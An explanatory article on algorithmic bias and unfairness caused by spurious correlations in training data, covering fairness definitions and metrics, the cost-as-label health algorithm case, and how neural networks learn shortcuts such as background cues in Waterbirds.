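# Algorithmic unfairness from incorrect correlations in training data, and how it differs from race and gender bias

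## What do algorithmic bias and algorithmic unfairness mean?

Algorithmic bias is, roughly, a systematic skew in a computer program's results. It matters most where organisations use programs to judge people, such as programs that help banks decide who gets a loan, courts estimate who will commit another crime, or hospitals diagnose patients. Public debate has mostly concerned race and gender. But a program can also misjudge people because the past cases it was trained on contained a pattern that was accidental, or that held in one place and not in another. The people it misjudges may have little else in common. Researchers call both problems "bias", but they do not all define the word the same way.

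### How a model learns from past cases

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and has training data consisting of records of 10,000 past loans. Each record contains facts about the borrower, called features, such as income, existing debt, years in the current job, postcode and first name. It also contains a label, "repaid" or "defaulted", which is the outcome the lender wants to predict. A learning algorithm processes the records and produces a model, which is a rule that uses a new applicant's features to predict the label. In debates about bias, "algorithm" nearly always means this finished model, and Fazelpour and Danks (2021) use the two words interchangeably in *Algorithmic bias*.

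The prediction usually starts as a score between 0 and 1. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, liken the ideal score to a lookup table that gives, for every combination of features, the share of people with that combination who repaid. The lender then picks a threshold. The best threshold is one half if a bad loan costs as much as turning away a good customer, and higher if bad loans cost more. But no lender can fill in the whole table. Five features with ten possible values each make 100,000 combinations, so with 10,000 loans on file, at least nine in ten combinations have no past borrower. The learning algorithm has to fill the gaps by generalising from borrowers who are partly similar.

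The model relies on correlations, which are features and labels that tend to occur together in the training records, but the records do not show why. High incomes go with repaid loans because people with money can pay their debts, but nothing in the data distinguishes that link from a coincidence. *Algorithmic Fairness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of training data that happen to contain several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted. The model may learn that the name predicts default and give the next Jamila a lower score than her finances justify.

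### Definitions of algorithmic bias

Fazelpour and Danks begin with a sense of bias in which an algorithm is biased if its output, performance or impact deviates systematically from some norm or standard. This is more neutral than the everyday sense, in which bias is a fault. Any lending model will get some applicants wrong, and a score of 0.7 is correct if seven in ten people with that score repay, even though the other three do not. Errors become bias when they are systematic, meaning that they run in the same direction for the same sort of case.

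A model can be biased relative to a statistical, moral, legal or social standard, and it can meet one standard while failing another. Fazelpour and Danks use the example of a university that predicts which students will succeed. If racism at the university has held minority students back, a model that accurately reproduces the past record has no statistical bias relative to that record, but it may well be morally biased. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) describes developers who accept a statistical bias to avoid a moral one, by deliberately training a healthcare model on data that reflect the distribution they want instead of the one that exists.

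Danks and London's plainest example of bias, a self-driving car, has nothing to do with race or gender. Engineers train the car only on data from Pittsburgh, though they intend it for use throughout the United States, and it learns local driving customs. The car may have no bias relative to Pittsburgh traffic, but it is biased relative to American traffic in general. The neutral definition covers both this car and Jamila's low score, but it also covers a great many other things, some of them harmless or even useful. Danks and London themselves complain that public discussion has applied the term "algorithmic bias" to so many different problems that it has little coherent content left. They think anyone who alleges bias should name the standard they are using.

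Other definitions require the bias to be based on people's attributes. In her 2026 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane defines algorithmic bias as unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes "based on racial, gender, or other attributes of an individual or a group". The deployed systems in her history of the subject fit this definition closely. They include face recognition products whose performance differed by gender and skin tone, and an Amazon recruitment algorithm that penalised women. The definition excludes the Pittsburgh car, since its errors depend on where it drives and not on anyone's attributes. Jamila's case is less clear, because "other attributes" is broad enough to include a first name, but the landmark cases in the entry all concern race or gender.

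Birhane also reports that Black feminist scholars and scholars of science and technology object to the term itself. They argue that "algorithmic bias" is so abstract that it makes racism or misogyny sound palatable, and makes the harm look like an accident for which nobody is responsible. The neutral definition is especially open to this objection because it covers both a car with Pittsburgh driving habits and the wrongful arrest of a Black man after a face recognition error. Using the same word for both can make the arrest sound like a technical fault. But a definition that requires race or gender to be involved leaves no word for what happens to someone who is denied a loan because of a coincidence in the data.

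An older definition, from Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), avoids that problem. It reserves "bias" for systems that discriminate systematically and unfairly against some individuals or groups in favour of others. A system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good, or assigns them a bad outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". The definition doesn't list specific attributes, so a first name counts if it is an inappropriate ground for refusing a loan. But because the definition makes all bias unfair, nobody can call a model biased without first deciding whether its errors are unfair.

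### Comparative and non-comparative fairness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an algorithm is used fairly if its use is fair in the ordinary sense, rather than by some special standard of "algorithmic fairness". People already disagree about what fairness in the ordinary sense is. The entry groups their views using the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between cases where what a person is due depends on how other people fare and cases where it does not.

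Comparative accounts define fairness as treating like cases alike. Deciding which cases are alike is difficult, as shown by a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does not use race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The tool therefore treated the two groups alike among defendants with the same score, but not among defendants who did not reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot be equal in both ways except in highly unusual circumstances.

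Fairness can also mean that similar people get similar predictions, a view usually called individual fairness. It suits Jamila's complaint well, because she can point to an applicant with the same finances and a different name. But somebody has to decide which applicants count as similar, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) observe in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a suitable measure of similarity can be hard to devise.

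On non-comparative accounts, a decision is unfair if it denies a person what she is owed, regardless of how others are treated. She may object that the model is inaccurate, either in general or about her. A lender that turned away most good borrowers in every group would be unfair in this way to every group, even though it treated them equally. She may also object to being judged by a generalisation. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a driver pays more for car insurance because bright red sports cars like hers have more accidents, even though she is highly skilled.

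Obscurity is another ground for calling a decision unfair. If the lender cannot or will not explain a refusal, the applicant has no way to find and correct a mistake. Jamila would have to learn that her name counted against her before she could object to it. Some philosophers think the lender also owes applicants an explanation out of respect, even when it would change nothing. Some people object to a machine making the decision at all, because it has no moral duties and cannot appreciate what is at stake.

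Some scholars reject these non-comparative accounts because they hold that fairness is comparative by nature, and would call the complaints above matters of justice instead. Human judgement is also often inaccurate, relies on generalisations and can be just as hard to explain, so a flawed model may still be an improvement on the loan officer it replaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as unsettled whether inaccuracy from flawed data is unfair or merely an error. Non-comparative accounts are still important for accidental patterns, because the people these patterns disadvantage may not form a group that anyone would think to compare.

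### Measuring fairness between groups

Most of the statistical measures compare groups. In their formulas, Y is the label (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not), Ŷ is the prediction (1 if the model predicts repayment and the lender approves the loan) and A is the applicant's group. P is a proportion of people, and the vertical bar means "among those for whom".

The true positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves:

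P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1)

The false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers whom the lender approves:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)

The second formula divides by everyone who would default, not by everyone who got a loan. Its result also depends on which outcome counts as "positive". In studies of crime, the positive outcome is usually reoffending, so a false positive is someone who got a high-risk score but did not reoffend.

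*Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example in which an orange group has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and a blue group has a rate of 0.4 for both. The table below applies those rates to 100 loan applicants in each group, assuming that 40 in each group would repay.

| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 28 | 16 |
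| Would default | 60 | 60 |
| Would default, but approved | 12 | 24 |
| True positive rate | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Approved in total | 40 | 40 |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = orange) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = blue)

The lender approves 40 of 100 applicants in each group, so this model satisfies it.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

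P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = orange) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = blue), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The model fails on both counts. In the blue group, good and bad borrowers have the same 40% chance of approval, so the model is no better than chance at telling them apart.

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, it allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without any ill will if the lender has little training data on one of the groups. Second, demographic parity can rule out a perfect model. If 60 orange applicants and 40 blue applicants would repay, from groups of equal size, a model that approved exactly those people would violate demographic parity, but it would satisfy equalized odds, as a perfect model always does. For cases where the main concern is rejecting applicants who would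 repay, they propose a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

Hardt and colleagues call these measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the predictions, the true outcomes and the group, not on how the model reached its predictions. The measures would have the same values whether the model gave someone a low score because of their debt or because of their first name.

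All of the comparisons also need someone to name the groups in advance and record who belongs to each. Hardt and colleagues assume data that include a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or religion. Suppose the lender compares women with men, and the model approves 700 of 1,000 good borrowers in each group. The true positive rates are equal, even if the 300 women it refused include every good borrower named Jamila. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lily Hu makes a related argument that a risk score may mean the same thing for Black and white people, or for men and women, but unless the model is perfectly accurate, it will not mean the same thing for every group to which a person belongs.

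### Working definitions

From here on, *algorithmic bias* means a systematic deviation of an algorithm's outputs from a stated statistical, moral or legal standard. Fazelpour and Danks use the term in a similar sense. If the definition mentioned race and gender, its wording alone would settle whether Jamila's case counts as algorithmic bias.

*Algorithmic unfairness* means algorithmic bias that wrongs or unjustifiably disadvantages the people it affects, whether or not the complaint compares them with others. Many studies measure it as a gap in error rates between groups, but such a gap does not always prove unfairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman treats a difference between groups in the balance of false positives and false negatives as only suggestive of unfairness, because that balance also depends on how common the outcome is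 in each group.

An *incorrect correlation* is a link in the training data between a feature and the label that either doesn't hold where people use the model or is irrelevant to the task. Most research papers call it a "spurious correlation".

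## When is a correlation in the data incorrect, and how does it get there?

An incorrect correlation starts out like any other correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define the link in the training data as follows:

P_train(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P_train(Y = y)

Y is still the label, but A, which stood for a group in the fairness formulas, is now any attribute of the input, such as a first name. The condition holds if the label is more common, or less common, among cases with the attribute than among all cases. Suppose that 10% of the borrowers in the lender's 10,000 records defaulted, including all three named Jamila. The probability of default is 0.1 overall and 1 given the name, so the name and the label are correlated.

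Income meets this condition too, and nobody would call its link with repayment incorrect. A second condition separates the two cases, namely that the link changes or vanishes where people use the model:

P_use(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P_train(Y = y | A = a)

If future applicants named Jamila default 10% of the time, like everyone else, the link between the name and default has vanished. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes spurious correlations as ones that tend to change when real-world data shift. Such change is a matter of degree. Even the link between income and repayment will change a little in a recession, so someone has to decide how large a change matters.

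Both formulas describe data. A model trained on the lender's records may or may not use the name.

### Four meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. It may be a coincidence, or a third factor may cause both variables. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not make the night any brighter, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is also stable, so someone could predict the tides fairly well by measuring the light.

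Machine learning researchers usually work with a fixed set of records, so they can't change one thing and see what happens to another. Bell and Wang studied what these researchers mean by "spurious". They searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, read a random 200 of the 713 results, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 frequently cited works. In these 65 works, researchers rarely judged a correlation by whether it was causal. They used four other tests, often without stating them.

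Under one test, a model should use only information that is relevant to its task. What counts as relevant depends on how someone has defined the task. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, of a man posing with a fish he has caught. The label is "tench", the species of fish. ImageNet has no label for "angler", so the man counts as irrelevant background, even though he probably saw himself as the subject of the photograph.

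Another is generalizability, which requires a correlation to hold in data the model has not seen. This is the closest of the four to the second formula. Bell and Wang object that no correlation holds under all possible conditions, and that researchers rarely specify which conditions they mean. The driving customs a self-driving car learns in Pittsburgh will probably still hold there next year but may not hold in Los Angeles.

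Some researchers judge a correlation by whether a human would use it. They have criticised image models for recognising animals by fur texture, when people rely more on shape. But visual perception differs between cultures, so it is unclear which humans a model should resemble. Resembling humans is also a strange requirement for a diagnostic model meant to outperform doctors, since it may do so by using patterns that doctors have missed.

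The last test is whether the correlation does harm. Online abuse often targets minorities, so comments that mention them are more likely to be abusive. This correlation is stable and generalizes, but a filter that relies on it will block harmless comments containing words like "gay" or "lesbian". By contrast, Bell and Wang doubt that much harm comes from a correlation in a popular collection of celebrity photographs, where 95% of the people with blond hair are women. Models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as a clue, and researchers call the correlation spurious because it involves a protected attribute.

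The tests can also give different answers about a single correlation. One example is the skilled driver who pays more for insurance because she owns a bright red sports car. Suppose red cars do crash more often, because people who like driving fast tend to buy them. Repainting her car would not make her safer, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it generalizes as long as fast drivers keep buying red cars, and a human underwriter might well use it too. Its relevance is debatable, because paint doesn't affect how anyone drives, but anything that predicts claims is arguably relevant if the task is only to predict them. Using the correlation makes the insurer's prices fit its claims better on average, but it harms careful owners of red cars, who pay more because other people speed.

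Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data alone and more often reflects what the developer or user wants. That seems right for relevance. It is less true of generalizability, which anyone can check once the developer has said where people will use the model. The working definition of an incorrect correlation combines the tests of relevance and generalizability. It leaves out harm, which belongs to the definition of algorithmic unfairness, and human-likeness, because a pattern that no human would use may still be a good one. On this definition, the red car correlation is incorrect only if a car's colour is irrelevant to pricing insurance.

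### How incorrect correlations enter data

Some incorrect correlations arise by chance. Suppose that first names have no effect on repayment, and that 1,000 of the names in the lender's records belong to exactly three borrowers each. If 10% of borrowers default, the chance that all three people with a given name default is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. On average, one of the 1,000 names will therefore belong only to borrowers who defaulted. Ye and colleagues list this kind of sampling noise among the main sources of spurious correlations. A given coincidence is less likely to persist as the lender collects more records, but each new feature it adds could also correlate with default by chance.

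Selective collection is a different problem, which occurs when some people are more likely than others to end up in the data. Collecting more records in the same way does not fix it. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) writes this as P(included | X) ≠ P(included), where X stands for a person's features. One of its examples is women with high cholesterol who are reluctant to seek medical care. Suppose 1,000 women with high cholesterol live near a clinic and 300 of them have heart disease. If 70% of the sick women stay away and all the others come, the clinic will have records of 90 cases among 790 women. The rate in the records would be 11% instead of the true 30%, so a model trained on them would underestimate the danger of high cholesterol in women.

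Liu and colleagues simulated selective collection by deleting 70% of the people in certain subgroups from four standard datasets. They trained five models on the remaining data and compared them with models trained on undistorted samples of the same size. The deletions widened the gap in error rates between groups for all five models in a dataset about income, but narrowed it for all five in datasets about bank customers and law students. Selective collection therefore does not always widen the gap between the groups that researchers compare.

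A correlation can also arise because the feature and the label have a common cause, as with the tides and the night light. Liu and colleagues mention models that use postcodes to predict income. Family wealth, for example, can affect both where people live and what they earn, but changing someone's address would not raise their salary. Such a correlation may last for years, but it fails when something changes the feature without changing the cause. If a manufacturer made red its cheapest colour, careful drivers would buy more red cars and colour would no longer predict speed well.

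Sometimes the correlation comes from how people produced the data. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs used to train language models, with labels for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote sentences to fit the labels, and an easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. Ravuru and Srivastava report that the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, so if a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are. This correlation reflects the crowdworkers' habits, and many sentences containing "never" contradict nothing. Medical images also contain traces of how they were made, such as the metal markers that technicians place next to a patient.

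A model does not necessarily rely on a correlation in its training data. In the same study, Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns of this kind on two language models trained on MNLI. They confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them, but RoBERTa on only six.

Finally, the label may measure the wrong thing. Developers who want to predict crime often have to use arrests as the label, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods. Using diagnoses to measure disease causes a similar problem. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 100 in every 1,000 people in each group had diabetes, medical records would list 71 cases per 1,000 uninsured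 people and 84 per 1,000 insured people. A model trained on these diagnoses would learn that uninsured people are less likely to have diabetes, and a screening programme that used it would miss some of the people least likely to have seen a doctor.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of medical need

The best-known example of a wrong label comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

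Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using its inputs, its risk scores and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether the programme would help them.

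The algorithm's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It predicted this spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median risk score, that spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

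Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed that Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same risk score.

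The discrepancy arose because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that poor patients can still have trouble getting to a doctor because of distance, transport, work or child care. They also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health care system less and that doctors perceive them differently. Low spending therefore correctly predicted low future spending, but it was a misleading sign of low need. Testing the algorithm on new patients would not have exposed the error if the testers had also used cost as the label.

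To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated it without the discrepancy. They repeatedly swapped a white patient just above the threshold for a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The proportion of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table gives results for the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

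| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the high-risk group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes a rise to 46.5% to this change, but that figure comes from the swapping simulation, which produced a larger increase.

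Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random from each level of risk. Obermeyer and colleagues say doctors corrected a small part of the bias, although the difference was not statistically significant in their own test.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its national data, which covered 3,695,943 patients. Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, using the same features and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

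Later writers disagree about how bad the original choice of label was. Obermeyer and colleagues call it reasonable in some respects, since the programme aimed partly to save money and predicting cost was standard in the industry. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) calls it "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how costs relate to needs in an unequal health care system. The algorithm's stated purpose, to identify patients with complex health needs, gives some support to this criticism. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the case to argue that obeying the law is not enough, because the algorithm broke no regulator's rule.

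The study still comes up in debates about newer systems. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), which examines how language models allocate medical care, cites it as an early example of bias from an apparently neutral process. In June 2026 the health policy organisation KFF interviewed Obermeyer about the industry's progress since the study. According to the episode description for KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), the discussion emphasised that the context around the data determines how useful and fair an AI system is. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, warns that US health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity.

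Cost is probably a poor measure of need for other people too. A white patient who lives far from a hospital or can't take time off work may also be sicker than their medical bills suggest. The main analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues compared only Black and white patients, so it can't show how many such people the algorithm missed. Runquist finds that the evidence on racial bias in health care AI is most extensive for Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

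## How does an incorrect correlation become a biased prediction?

An incorrect correlation in the training data does no harm until a model relies on it. Researchers call a feature used this way a shortcut, and the process shortcut learning. The data alone do not determine whether a model learns a shortcut, as the difference between BERT and RoBERTa showed. It also depends on how training works.

### Training minimises average error

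Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is, which is called the loss. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The usual training method, empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write this average as:

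(1/n) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training cases, xᵢ stands for the features of case i, yᵢ is its label, h(xᵢ) is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the loss. Σ means the sum over all the cases. The formula doesn't take into account what a feature means or why it correlates with the label, so using any feature that usually predicts the label correctly lowers the average loss.

Suppose a developer trains a model to diagnose pneumonia from 1,000 chest X-rays taken at two hospitals. The hospitals use different metal markers, and nearly all the pneumonia patients went to one of them. A shadow on the lung, the genuine cue, gives the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, while the marker, the shortcut, gives it in 95%. If the two cues' errors are independent, both cues are right in 0.8 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 760 cases. The table shows the other combinations.

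| | Patients | Rule that follows the marker | Rule that follows the shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clues right | 760 | right | right |
| Only the marker right | 190 | right | wrong |
| Only the shadow right | 40 | wrong | right |
| Neither right | 10 | wrong | wrong |
| Correct diagnoses | | 950 | 800 |

The choice of clue matters only when the marker and the shadow disagree. In those cases, the marker is right 190 times and the shadow 40 times, so the most accurate rule for these data is to always follow the marker. That rule is right for 95% of patients, but it misdiagnoses all 50 who break the pattern, including 40 it would have diagnosed correctly by following the shadow.

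A model that outputs a probability would still use the shadow. The odds are 19 to 1 that the marker is right and 4 to 1 that the shadow is right. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 19 × 4, or 76 to 1. When they disagree, the odds that the marker is right are 19 ÷ 4, or 4.75 to 1, a probability of 83%. The shadow therefore changes the predicted probability, but with a threshold of one half it never changes the diagnosis.

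If the model is then used at a third hospital, where the markers are unrelated to illness, the marker will be right half the time and the model's accuracy will fall to 50%, no better than chance. A model that used only the shadow would still score 80%.

The 50 misdiagnosed patients need not share a sex or any other protected attribute. If they are 25 of the 500 men and 25 of the 500 women, the error rate is 5% for both sexes. A developer who compared men with women would find no gap, even though the model misdiagnoses every patient who is an exception to the pattern and no one else.

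In this example the marker is the better clue in the training data, so a method that minimises average error should use it. But neural networks, the models behind most modern image and language systems, also rely on shortcuts when a genuine cue would predict the outcome as well or better.

### The Waterbirds test

The standard demonstration is an image test called Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. A model has to decide whether the bird in a picture is a waterbird or a landbird. The background shows either water or land, and it matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images, according to *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, 2025). As in the X-ray example, about 50 of every 1,000 training images do not fit the pattern.

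In the bird images, by contrast, the bird alone always determines the correct label. A person who knew birds could recognise a duck in a wood while ignoring the scenery. A model that did the same could in principle classify every image correctly, so relying on the scenery offers no advantage in accuracy over relying on the bird.

Two types of bird and two types of background make four subgroups. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are common in the training data, while waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are rare. Researchers measure accuracy in each subgroup and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary training produced an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%.

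Waterbirds is popular partly because researchers know what the shortcut is and can label every image with its background. Developers of real systems usually don't have that information. The test can show that networks use the background when they don't need to, but not how often networks use similar shortcuts in practice.

### Networks tend to learn simple features first

One reason is simplicity bias, which Ye and colleagues define as a tendency of deep neural networks to favour simpler patterns over more complex ones, even when all of them predict the label equally well. For example, blue water is easier to detect than the shape of a bill, so a network may classify a bird by the water around it.

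*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how strong this tendency can be. The training images had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always matched the label, while the digit matched it only 95% of the time, so the vehicle was the more reliable feature as well as the more complex one. The researchers trained networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights (its internal numbers) in small steps that reduce the loss. On a test set where all four combinations of digit and vehicle were equally common, worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination the networks did worst on, was 0.81%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the networks were predicting the label that went with the digit almost every time the digit and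 vehicle disagreed.

The researchers then retrained only the last layer of each network, using data in which digit and label were no longer correlated. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.04%. The earlier layers must therefore have already contained much information about the vehicles that the last layer had hardly used.

This result helps to explain an older one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which the digit and the vehicle both matched the label perfectly. Replacing the vehicle did not change the predictions, which depended entirely on the digit. Larger networks and combinations of several networks behaved the same way. But the 2026 paper found that the strongest components of such networks do pick up the vehicle half. A network can apparently learn a genuine cue and still not base its predictions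 on it.

Researchers do not agree on what makes a feature simple. One answer is that a simple feature varies a lot in the raw data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) used handwritten digits in which 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high digits were green. Colour accounted for about a quarter of all the variation between images, and networks learned it early. Another answer is that a simple feature is coarse. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained to recognise textures relied on a few coarse patterns, although many finer ones predicted the label better.

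Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more general account. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. Leaving out a constant, its length is:

L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe rule p, N is the number of training cases, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per case due to the rule's imperfect predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and a genuine rule takes 1,000, but the shortcut needs 0.3 more bits per case. The shortcut gives the shorter total description until N reaches 3,000, when its extra 0.3 × N bits equal the 900 bits it saves. With more cases than that, the genuine rule gives the shorter description.

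To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was low or high, using images in which colour was a simple clue but less reliable than the digit's shape. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, where 1 would be perfect. The switch was more gradual in the networks than in the theory, because a network can use both features at once.

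More data did not always help. In other images, the researchers hid small watermarks that were harder to learn than the digit's shape but predicted the label better. Given enough data, the networks switched from the shape to the watermarks, even though the watermarks would be useless on images from elsewhere. Likewise, the marker in the X-rays is both simpler than the shadow and more accurate, so a million more X-rays from the same two hospitals would not push the model to stop using it.

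### Exceptions count for little in the average

A second reason is that few training cases reveal the shortcut's weakness. As Gourabathina and colleagues point out, average loss is the sum of each subgroup's loss multiplied by its share of the population. For the rule that follows the marker, the average error in the X-ray example is:

0.95 × 0% + 0.05 × 100% = 5%

The rule that follows the shadow is wrong for 20% of the patients who fit the pattern and 20% of those who don't, so its average error is 20%. Minimising average error favours the rule that follows the marker, but minimising error in the worst-off subgroup would favour the shadow rule, because its highest subgroup error is 20%, compared with 100% for the marker rule.

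Small numbers matter even if a genuine pattern could get every case right. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a case simple enough to analyse mathematically, in which the label depends on whether two yes-or-no features differ. Neither feature predicts the label alone, so the network has to learn how they combine. A third feature, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a small share λ of cases. The remaining features are noise.

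They proved that SGD learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. At first, the genuine pattern grows at a similar proportional rate, but the shortcut has a large head start. Soon the network classifies most cases correctly and with confidence. Those cases then contribute little to further learning, and the exceptions are too few to compensate, so the genuine pattern nearly stops growing.

If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, then as the number of features grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on cases that fit the shortcut and 0% on cases that don't. This happens even when the network has roughly as much training data as it would need to learn the genuine pattern if there were no shortcut.

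When exceptions are more common, the network can recover. In simulations with a larger λ, reliance on the shortcut rose and then fell, and the genuine pattern emerged after about 500 training steps. The network eventually classified both kinds of case perfectly, although part of it still encoded the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also worked out an idealised version with a single neuron. Once the shortcut has settled, the genuine pattern grows at the rate:

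R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.28 if 5% of cases are exceptions and 0.09 if 1% are. With a fifth as many exceptions, the network learns the genuine pattern about three times more slowly. The proof shows that the simplicity of an incorrect correlation and the rarity of its exceptions reinforce each other. However, it covers only a small network and an artificial task, so we should not expect these exact rates in a medical model.

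### Large models can memorise the exceptions

So far, each wrong answer has counted the same. In practice, most networks train with a loss that also depends on confidence. The standard choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A confident mistake therefore adds much more to the loss than one made with low confidence.

This changes the weight of the exceptions during training. If the X-ray model follows the marker with 60% confidence, the 50 exceptions account for about 9% of the total loss. If its confidence rises to 99%, they account for about 96%, because the model assigns 99% probability to the wrong answer for each exception. At that point, getting the exceptions right would greatly reduce the loss.

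A network can fit the exceptions by learning the genuine cue. With enough capacity, it can also memorise them using details unique to each case, such as one patient's unusual rib or a scratch on another's image. The training loss then falls to nearly zero, and training no longer pushes the network towards the genuine cue.

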